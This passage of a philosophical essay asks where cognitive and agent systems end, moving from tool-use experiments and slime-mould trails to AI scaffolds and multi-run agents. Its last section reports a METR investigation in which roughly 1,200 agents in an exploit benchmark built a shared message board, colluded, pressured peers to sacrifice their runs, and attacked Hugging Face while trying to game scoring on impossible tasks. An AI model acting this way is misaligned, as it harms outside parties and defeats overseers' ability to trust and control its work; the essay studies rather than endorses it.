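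Pratviel, Deschodt-Arsac and colleagues (2022), in *Tool Embodiment Is Reflected in Movement Multifractal Nonlinearity*, improved on the earlier experiments in two ways. First, they compared each recording with 40 scrambled copies, which kept the strength of the variation at every frequency but destroyed any further relations between fast and slow movements. A recording passed their test if it was more multifractal than its copies. Second, they included a group without a tool. Of 74 students playing a version of the herding game, 38 used a mouse and 36 moved the pointer with a bare hand tracked by cameras.

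The recordings passed in 187 of 190 cases with the mouse and 174 of 180 with the bare hand. This is good evidence against the objection that ordinary correlations explain everything. But the pattern appears just as reliably without a mouse, so finding it can't show that a mouse has become part of the system.

Pratviel and colleagues also found a wider spread of exponents with the mouse, and suggest that the extended system had richer interactions. But the mouse slides on a table and has its own weight, and the sensor was inside the mouse in one group and on the back of the hand in the other. Either difference could affect the spread. Favela and colleagues also note that researchers have linked both wider and narrower spreads to poor health, so it isn't settled that a wider spread is a good sign.

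### Changing the tool and changing the activity

Mutual manipulability, a test the philosopher Carl Craver developed for explanations in neuroscience, doesn't depend on the pattern of anyone's movements. If stimulating a region of the brain changes how well a patient memorises words, and giving her words to memorise changes the activity in that region, the region is a component of whatever does the memorising. Kaplan (2012), in *How to demarcate the boundaries of cognition*, uses the test to decide whether things outside the body can be components too.

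The test is whether changing the mouse affects the steering and vice versa, and both halves are easy to apply to the herding game. When Dotov and colleagues introduced their fault in the mouse, the steering got worse. If we ask the player to keep the target in the top left corner instead of the centre, the mouse moves differently. The mouse therefore passes both halves.

The second half of the test excludes background conditions. Cutting off the electricity stops the steering, but asking the player to steer somewhere else doesn't change the electricity supply. Without some such requirement, a system would grow to include everything that affects it, a danger Gillett (2022) calls "cognitive bloat". The test therefore improves on the crude inference that Adams and Aizawa complained about, in which any connection to a system is enough to make something part of it.

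The two-part test still counts too much as part of the system. If the target moves faster, the player has to steer differently, and if she steers differently, the target moves differently. The target therefore passes both parts of the test, as the mouse does, even though it is what she is trying to control.

| | Does changing it change the steering? | Does changing the steering change it? | Does it adjust in ways that help? |
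|---|---|---|---|
| Player's hand | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mouse | Yes | Yes | No |
| Target | Yes | Yes | No, it moves away from the pointer |
| Electricity supply | Yes | No | No |

Krickel argues in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists' Mutual Manipulability Criterion* that this criterion is not enough by itself to determine whether cognition extends beyond the body. The target illustrates the difficulty. It belongs to the activity of herding in the trivial sense that a sheep does, but that doesn't settle whether cognition extends to it.

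The second half of the test is also open to doubt, because we can't change the steering by itself. We have to tell the player something, which changes what she does with her hand, which pushes the mouse. This looks like an ordinary chain of causes, and the mouse could be at the end of it without being part of the system. *From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension* defends the test by treating such cases as continuous reciprocal causation, in which each thing keeps affecting the other and neither comes first. It argues that causes in such a system can also be constituents. That seems a fair description of the hand and the pointer, but it fits the pointer and the target equally well.

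The last column of the table applies the coordination criterion. The criterion excludes the target for the same reason it excludes a chess opponent. It also excludes the mouse, which moves the pointer by the same rule whatever the player is trying to do. A mouse that slowed the pointer whenever the player's hand shook would come closer to meeting the criterion, because it would make up for some of her errors. A mouse that did this only when her task needed a steady pointer would meet it fully.

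The tests also give different results for the three seconds of the fault. Dotov and colleagues hold that the mouse became less integrated with the player. Under mutual manipulability it remained a component, because moving it still moved the pointer, though badly. If the test is compensation, we would expect to find the most during the fault, because the player had to correct for the mouse's errors, though only she was compensating.

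Neither half of Kaplan's test separates Bohr's two grips. Whether a person is exploring a wall with the stick or examining the stick itself, the stick affects what she does and what she does affects the stick. A better test is to knock the stick sideways. If she is following the wall, she will bring the tip back to it. If she is finding out how heavy the stick is, she may let it swing, because she can judge the weight from the swing. Her response depends on her task, so other people can use it to tell whether the stick is her instrument or her object. The test doesn't show that the stick is part of her, because the stick itself doesn't adjust in either case.

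### A slime mould and its trail

A trail differs from a stick or a mouse because the creature that uses it also makes it. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with many nuclei and no brain. *From representations to servomechanisms to oscillators* explains that the mould moves by pushing out parts of itself in any direction and can find its way through mazes. It leaves slime wherever it has been and usually avoids crawling over this slime again.

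In 2012, Chris Reid and colleagues tested whether a slime mould's trail of slime helps it to navigate, using a problem that engineers often set for robots. They placed a slime mould in front of a U-shaped barrier with sugar on the other side. The sugar spread through the jelly in the dish, so a creature that only moved towards higher concentrations would enter the U and stay there. To reach the food, the slime mould had to move away from it for a while. On clean jelly, 96% of the slime moulds reached the food within five days, compared with 33% on jelly already coated with slime.

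On a clean surface, the slime mould enters the trap, covers the dead end with slime, and then avoids the covered area, which leads it back out and around the barrier. On a coated surface, visited and unvisited places are equally slimy, so the slime mould can't use the slime to navigate, just as Otto couldn't use his notebook if every page were filled with addresses.

The coating might hinder slime moulds simply because slime is unpleasant or difficult to crawl over. If so, it should also delay them in an open dish with no barrier, so comparing the two dishes would show how much of the effect comes from the trap. Every route on a coated surface leads over slime, so the 33% must have crossed it. Their avoidance of slime is therefore a preference that other influences can outweigh.

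The slime mould also keeps a record inside its body. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on slime moulds, describes how tubes close to food get thicker while more distant ones shrink. This pattern stores the direction of the food and affects how the slime mould responds when it finds more food in the same direction. Everyone would count the tubes as part of the slime mould, and like the trail, they record what happened earlier and affect where it goes next.

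The slime mould's tubes and its trail differ in how they change. A tube can thicken or shrink when conditions change, whereas the slime stays where it is until something covers it or washes it away. If an experimenter wiped away a patch of slime, the slime mould would have to crawl there again to restore it. In this respect the trail resembles the notebook, whose user has to correct its entries.

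### Coordination through marks

Sims gives trails a larger role in *Boundary objects, trading zones, and stigmergy*. His theory, the coordinated systems approach, treats a cognitive system as a loose collection of processes that produce goal-directed behaviour because features of the environment coordinate them, without a central controller. These features often result from what the system did earlier. The biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé named this kind of coordination stigmergy in 1959, after studying how termites build.

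A termite drops a pellet of sand containing a scent. The scent makes other termites carrying pellets more likely to drop theirs nearby, so a small heap grows without any termite needing a plan of the mound. If part of the mound breaks, the scent and airflow change, and nearby termites switch from building to repairing.

Sims requires two things of coordination. First, something must track how far a task has got and trigger the next step at the right time. On a building site, the dryness of the concrete does this, because the builders start on the walls once the foundations are dry. Second, the coordination must respond when the task changes. If the concrete cracks, the builders have to repair it before they continue. Similarly, a driver waiting at a roundabout normally goes when the car in front of her has left it, but if two cars collide, her task becomes calling an ambulance.

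No driver has to want traffic to flow smoothly. Each wants to reach her own exit, and the road and its rules turn this into smooth traffic. Sims concludes that a goal may belong to the whole system even if no element of it has that goal. The example is similar to the market that relieves a wheat shortage, and it is open to the same doubt. If the city wanted slower traffic, the drivers wouldn't adjust until somebody changed the signs.

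Sims can reply that his theory includes slower processes, which make the elements of a system sensitive to the right marks. For termites, natural selection did this. As an apprentice, a builder learns to tell when concrete is ready. If we include these slower processes, the way drivers respond to a roundabout does depend on the city's goal, because planners and lawmakers have shaped the road and its rules for that purpose. The system is then much larger, because it includes the planners.

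The theory also allows people to coordinate through an object they understand differently. Sims discusses the physicists and engineers who developed radar during the Second World War. The fields inside the metal tubes that carried the microwaves were too complicated to calculate, so the physicist Julian Schwinger represented the tubes as simple electrical circuits. The engineers could use the circuits without knowing the physics behind them, and the physicists didn't have to learn the engineers' methods. Each group adjusted to the other through the circuit diagrams, much as Otto and his sister do through their shopping list.

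The strongest reason to count a mark as part of a coordinated system is that the coordination depends on it. The mound doesn't adjust by itself, but without it the termites couldn't adjust to one another. The same is true of the slime mould's trail, except that the slime mould coordinates with its own earlier movements. The slime it left an hour ago affects what it does now.

Not everything a system uses in this way is necessarily part of it. This doesn't trouble Sims, who thinks we should understand systems as processes and not assume they are clearly separable from their environments. That may be right for explaining how a mound gets built, but anyone who wants to know where the termite colony ends still has to decide whether the mound is part of it.

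### Memory, tool or surroundings

We could call the slime mould's trail a memory, a tool or a feature of its surroundings, and experiments can partly separate these descriptions.

If the trail is a tool, we might expect the slime mould to use it more when it is useful. The slime mould might leave more slime in a trap than in an open dish, or avoid slime more strongly when it is stuck. If it leaves the same amount everywhere and always responds the same way, calling the trail a tool isn't very informative, though the trail may still help the slime mould escape.

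If the trail is merely part of the surroundings, its origin shouldn't matter. An experimenter could test this by washing the slime away and painting something else that slime moulds avoid, such as a weak salt solution, in the same places. The slime mould should then escape just as often. But that result wouldn't disprove that the trail is a memory, because Otto would also reach the museum if somebody secretly replaced his notebook with a perfect copy.

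If the trail is a memory, the slime mould should explore a patch again after we wipe it clean, and stay away from an unexplored patch after we put slime on it. However, we would predict the same if the slime were only an unpleasant part of the dish. The two descriptions differ about what counts as a mistake. Suppose one slime mould has explored the left half of a trap and another has explored the right half of an identical trap, and we swap them. Each may now avoid the other's slime and search the half it has already searched. Both have misremembered if the trail is a memory, but if it is part of the surroundings, they have responded normally to the slime in front of them.

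We can't use a record of their movements to choose between these descriptions, because the movements are the same in each. We can still ask whether the slime mould and its trail adjust to each other. They do during an escape, in the sense that each movement changes the trail, the changed trail redirects the next movement, and together they bring the slime mould closer to the food. The trail also depends to some extent on the outcome, because the slime mould would explore and leave slime in other places if the food were elsewhere. This is a reason to include the trail in the system that escapes from the trap, even though the slime mould makes all the changes to it. Once the slime mould has settled at the food, the slime in the trap no longer affects what it does.

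## AI systems made of a model, tools, notes and copies

A slime mould gets out of a trap by avoiding the slime it left earlier, and an AI system can use a text file in a similar way. A language model continues text. By itself it can't open a file, run a program or remember one conversation in the next. Developers therefore put it inside a scaffold, software that calls the model again and again, carries out the commands it writes, and stores notes for later. The AI industry calls the result an agent, but at least five things have some claim to the name:

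- the weights, which are the billions of numbers that training fixed and that determine how the model responds
- one run, in which the model works through a single stretch of text
- the model together with its scaffold
- a series of runs joined by stored notes
- many copies working together.

### A repair in three sessions

Suppose a library's lending program charges some fines a day early, and a developer asks an AI system to fix it until all 40 of its automated tests pass. In the first session, the model raises the number of passing tests from 22 to 31 and writes in a notes file that the remaining errors happen when the clocks change. The session ends when the model runs out of room for more text. The model starts the second session with no memory of the first. It reads the notes, rewrites the code for clock changes, and finds that only 28 tests pass. It undoes the change, traces the errors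 to public holidays, corrects the notes, and gets 37 tests to pass. In the third session, it reads the corrected notes and fixes the remaining errors.

| Candidate | Does it last through all three sessions? | Does it adjust to the wrong note? | Does it complete the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Yes | No, they never change | Not by themselves |
| One run | No | Only the second run does | No, each run does a part |
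| The model and scaffold without the notes | Yes | No, and it forgets what it learned in each session | Only if one session is enough |
| The runs joined by notes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Several copies at once | No, only one runs at a time | No | No |

The weights help explain why the second run could recognise the mistake, much as Otto's schooling explains why he can read his notebook. But the repair doesn't depend on keeping the same weights. If the developer switched to another company's model for the second run, that model could still use the notes to continue the task.

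As with Otto and his notebook, the runs make all the corrections, but the runs and the notes adjust to each other over the three sessions. This is a good reason to count the notes as part of the system that repairs the program.

Wu and Or (2025), in *Towards Open Complex Human—AI Agents Collaboration System for Problem-Solving and Knowledge Management*, compare changes like a switch of model to the ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one by one until none of the originals is left. They suggest that an agent remains the same agent as long as its interface, the boundary across which it exchanges information with the world, stays coherent. By that criterion, it would remain the same agent after a switch of model. But if somebody deleted the notes after the first session, the interface would be unchanged, and yet the system would have to work out again in the second session what it had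 learned in the first, so for this task the notes do more than the interface to connect the sessions.

Wu and Or also doubt that today's AI agents are agents in the way people are, because anyone can copy them or swap their memory modules, whereas a person's memory, emotions and reasoning are too interwoven to separate. This may be a reason to deny that the series of runs is a lasting individual, but the runs and notes could still be working together on the repair.

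*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) offers a way to measure how much an agent relies on records in its surroundings. An agent has moved some of its memory outside itself if it would need more internal capacity to reach the same goal without those records. To test this, one compares the normal environment with a copy that has the same observations, actions and rewards, but in which nothing the agent observes now guarantees what it observed before. For any present observation *o* and earlier observation *o*′, the copy satisfies

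P(*o*′ earlier | *o* now) ≤ 1 − ε,

where ε is a number between 0 and 1. If ε is 0.1, no present observation can make an earlier one more than 90% certain. For the library program, a rough equivalent would be to scramble the notes and see how much more text a single run would have to hold to repair as many faults. This would show how far the runs depend on the notes. They might depend just as much on a log kept by some other program, however, so it wouldn't show that the notes are part of the agent.

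A system can keep notes for a long time and still exist only for one task. *Agents in the Large* (2026) calls a system an "agent in the small" if its design organises nothing larger than a bounded task, even if it works for hours and reuses what it has learned. The repair system is an agent in the small if its notes have no further use once all 40 tests pass. In that case, it is more like the taxi driver who coordinates with Otto for one ride than the notebook Otto uses for nearly everything.

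### Control and coupling

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) proposes drawing the boundary of an AI agent by controllability and coupling. Controllability depends on who can change a thing. The public Wikipedia belongs to the environment because other people may edit it unexpectedly, but an offline copy that only the agent may write to counts as internal memory, even if the articles are the same. Similarly, running code on the agent's own virtual machine counts as reasoning, while running it on an outside machine counts as an action in the world.

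Parts are coupled when they depend on one another. For example, a developer might use one prompt to have a model propose repairs and another to have it judge them. If the developer designed the two prompts for each other and neither works without the other, they are components of a single agent. If each is useful on its own, it may be better to speak of two agents.

The controllability and coupling tests can disagree about what is part of an agent. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses controllability and defines the environment as whatever the agent can't modify. Under this definition, the agent doesn't include Wikipedia, a compiler (a program that translates code into a form computers can run) or any second model that acts as a judge. But if a developer designed the judge and the agent for each other, the coupling test would count the judge as part of the agent.

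Control also differs from coordination. An agent might have a private copy of Wikipedia that it never edits. The copy would help it as a shelf of reference books does, without ever adjusting. The reverse can happen with the notes on the library program. If the developer can edit them, the AI system has less control over them, which weakens the case for counting them as part of it. But the repair goes better if she uses that access to correct the note about clock changes.

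Another problem with controllability is that we have to choose the agent before we can ask what it controls. No single reader controls the public Wikipedia, but its editors together do, so it would be an internal memory for the editors as a group. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* allows practitioners to choose any framing that is consistent and useful for their work. This is reasonable for designing software, but it doesn't determine which of the five candidates is the agent.

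### Goals in one place and plans in another

Perhaps none of these candidates has everything an agent needs. Pursuing a goal requires specifying it, knowing the situation, making a plan and acting, and a different system can do each of these. A driver with a satnav chooses the destination and steers, while the satnav plans the route using traffic reports from other people's phones. The executor of a will plans and acts to achieve a goal set by someone who has died.

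In the library example, the goal is in the developer's instructions and the planning happens in the model. The test results and notes provide knowledge of the situation, and the scaffold provides the capacity to change files. Good planning alone therefore doesn't show that the model has a goal of its own, just as a person can work out how a burglar would get into a house without wanting to rob it. The model may still have goals of its own even though the developer wrote the instructions, since training may have given it tendencies that distort its plans.

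A complete list of who does which job does not show whether the parts coordinate. The developer might write her instructions and go on holiday, or she might read the notes every evening and change the instructions when a test turns out to be wrong. The goal comes from her in both cases, but she and the AI system adjust to each other only in the second, so only then is there good reason to count her as part of the system that does the repair.

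### All 32 combinations of five components

Developers often add components to a scaffold on the assumption that more of them will help. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested this with five common ones:

- planning: an instruction to break the task into steps
- tools: commands for searching, looking up keywords and submitting an answer
- memory: an instruction to keep track of what the model has found
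- structured reasoning: a fixed format for each step of an argument
- reflection: an instruction to assess its own work after each step.

Each of the five components can be on or off, which gives 32 combinations. Liu ran all of them on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, with 100 questions each from HotpotQA, where answers require several facts, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Liu also ran all 32 on the larger Llama 3.1 70B with HotpotQA, a selection on two Qwen models, and only eight on Claude Haiku 4.5. HotpotQA scores range from 0 to 1, depending on how well the words of an answer match the correct one.

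| Model and questions | Tools alone | Best combination | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, HotpotQA | 0.284 | 0.284 (tools alone) | 0.210 |
| Llama 8B, maths | 22% | 43% (tools, structured reasoning, reflection) | 24% |
| Llama 70B, HotpotQA | 0.369 | 0.441 (tools and reflection) | 0.372 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HotpotQA | 0.396 | No clear best | 0.398 |

Liu describes the losses as interference between components. Some of the apparent loss may be luck, because the best of 31 smaller combinations will often beat the full set by chance. For the first row, Liu repeated the comparison with ten random seeds, and tools alone still did better, averaging 0.233 against 0.177. The other rows each come from one seed, and the gap for the larger Llama isn't statistically significant. The table also exaggerates the value of tools, because without that component the model had no command for submitting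 its answer.

To find out whether the components changed one another's effects, Liu fitted a formula to the small model's 32 HotpotQA scores:

score = *c* + *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*₅*s*₅.

Here *c* is the score with no components, each *s* is 1 if a component is on and 0 if it is off, and each *w* is that component's fixed gain or loss. The formula accounts for about 92% of the variation. Adding a term for every pair of components made it worse at predicting scores it hadn't been fitted to, so most of the interference seems to be a fixed loss. Planning, for example, lowers the score by about 0.03 on average, and the loss doesn't depend much on which other components are on.

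The largest exception involves tools, structured reasoning and reflection. Adding structured reasoning to tools lowers the score from 0.284 to 0.217, and adding reflection instead lowers it to 0.212. If these losses added up, all three together would score 0.145, but they score 0.271. After adjusting for how the components perform without tools, Liu estimates the surplus at 0.175, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.352. Liu treats this result as exploratory, and the surplus is close to zero for the maths problems.

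Liu's figures show that reflection alone raises the maths score from 22% to 33%, which contradicts Liu's claim that no single addition to tools helps. That claim, if true, would make the winning trio a good example of parts that work only together.

Interference between the components is evidence that they are coupled, because they probably compete for the limited text the model can use while it answers. They could still belong to one agent, since parts of one person also interfere with each other, as when the students with the faulty computer mouse counted more slowly. Good results wouldn't prove coordination, because parts can help with a task without adjusting to one another.

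To test for coordination, we would have to disturb a component while the model is answering a question, for example by making a search return the wrong article, and see whether reflection led the model to search again. Liu switched the components on or off in advance and allowed at most four steps per question, which left little time to recover from an error. The study included no coding tasks, and extra components did less harm in more capable models, so the results may not apply to a system that spends three sessions repairing a program.

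### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI system has to exploit a given weakness in software. It launched tens of thousands of runs, and each was supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes the way many of them came to work together. METR calls each run an agent.

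About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared board. Within five days, they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many of the agents had impossible tasks because the weakness involved couldn't produce the required result. They were looking for a general way to get a passing score anyway, and targeted Hugging Face to look for clues about the scoring.

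We could describe these agents as a crowd whose members happened to behave alike, as several agents that cooperated, or as a single agent for the task of beating the test. The descriptions lead to different predictions.

| What happens | A crowd | Several cooperating agents | One agent for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody blocks the messages | Each carries on much as before | Each loses the others' help | The parts can't finish the task |
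| An agent stops in the middle of a job | Nobody takes over | Others take over if it helps them | Others take over even if it doesn't help them |
| An agent can pass its own test at the group's expense | It does so | It often does so | It usually refrains |

Nobody ran these tests, but some events were similar. On July 9, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, from which it learned that it could skip an inspection the founder had already made. This resembles the second session of the library repair, except that the founder was still running and could answer questions. The new agent then sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work from the new agent, directly or through others.

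The agents also developed signals such as HOLD and VETO to avoid disrupting one another's work, though they still had conflicts. METR thinks a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached some of the milestones they reached together. But they hadn't found a general way to beat the scoring by July 13, and METR says it is hard to tell how much their coordination helped and how much it distracted them.

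Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but would give the others useful information. Several crashed or ended their own runs this way. The wheat farmers who stop planting when it no longer pays would not have done this, so it is evidence that the group was more than a market. But recruiters had to persuade the volunteers, sometimes with considerable pressure, and often chose agents that had little budget left. One recruiter told an agent that it had already disqualified itself and had no score to lose. Because these agents gave up very little, an agent sacrificing its result when it was about to pass would be stronger evidence that the group was a single agent.

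At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, apparently because of something outside their control. METR's analysis had identified eleven agents as the attack's most important coordinators, and all of them had stopped by early that day. The attack lost momentum and hadn't recovered when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13. If the remaining agents had reorganised and carried on, that would have been good evidence of compensation. Their failure to do so is weaker evidence against it, because so many agents stopped together and the attack had produced little that helped with the scoring.

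The agents were therefore more than a crowd when they worked on particular projects, such as the attack, because they divided the work and changed what they did in response to one another's findings. But the evidence doesn't support treating all 1,200 as a single agent. Each started with its own task, and the general way of cheating they were looking for would have helped most of them individually. As in the cockpit, the members' separate goals explain much of what the group did.

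Controllability isn't enough to determine where the system's boundary lies, because the board, like the public Wikipedia, was part of the environment for any one agent but an internal memory for all 1,200 together.

### Shared weights and coordination

About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents with the same weights and similar tasks will often do similar things even if they exchange no information, just as genetically identical bacteria may in separate flasks. When the founder set up the main board, it didn't know that other agents had started a different one about five hours earlier. Since the two boards arose separately, their resemblance is evidence of similar agents rather than coordination.

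Similarity can make coordination easier. Agents often understood very short messages that seemed to leave out necessary context, and METR suggests this was because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. But similarity can also hinder coordination, as in Riedl's guessing game, where players who all guess alike keep missing the target.

The rush to join the attack could have either cause. METR looked at 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack began and found that over 90% joined, most of them soon after one agent reported a breakthrough. Each copy may have reacted to the news in the same way, as people in a cinema all head for the exit when they hear an alarm. But a shared reaction doesn't explain how they then divided the work. Coordinators assigned them to different parts, whereas copies that only reacted alike would all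 have done the same part.

We could separate the two causes in a simulation by giving copies of the model the same tasks with and without a board. Whatever they still did alike without the board would come from their weights and tasks. In a third version, each copy could read an old recording of the board and follow other agents' advice, but no agent would respond to what the copy wrote. If the copies did just as well with the recording as with the live board, they would have needed the information on the board but not mutual adjustment.

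METR's records can't replace this experiment. OpenAI selected the transcripts by searching for signs of the board or the intrusion, so they contain little evidence of how the same model behaved when it found neither. METR also used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. It warns that this model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it read about and may have exaggerated how well they coordinated.
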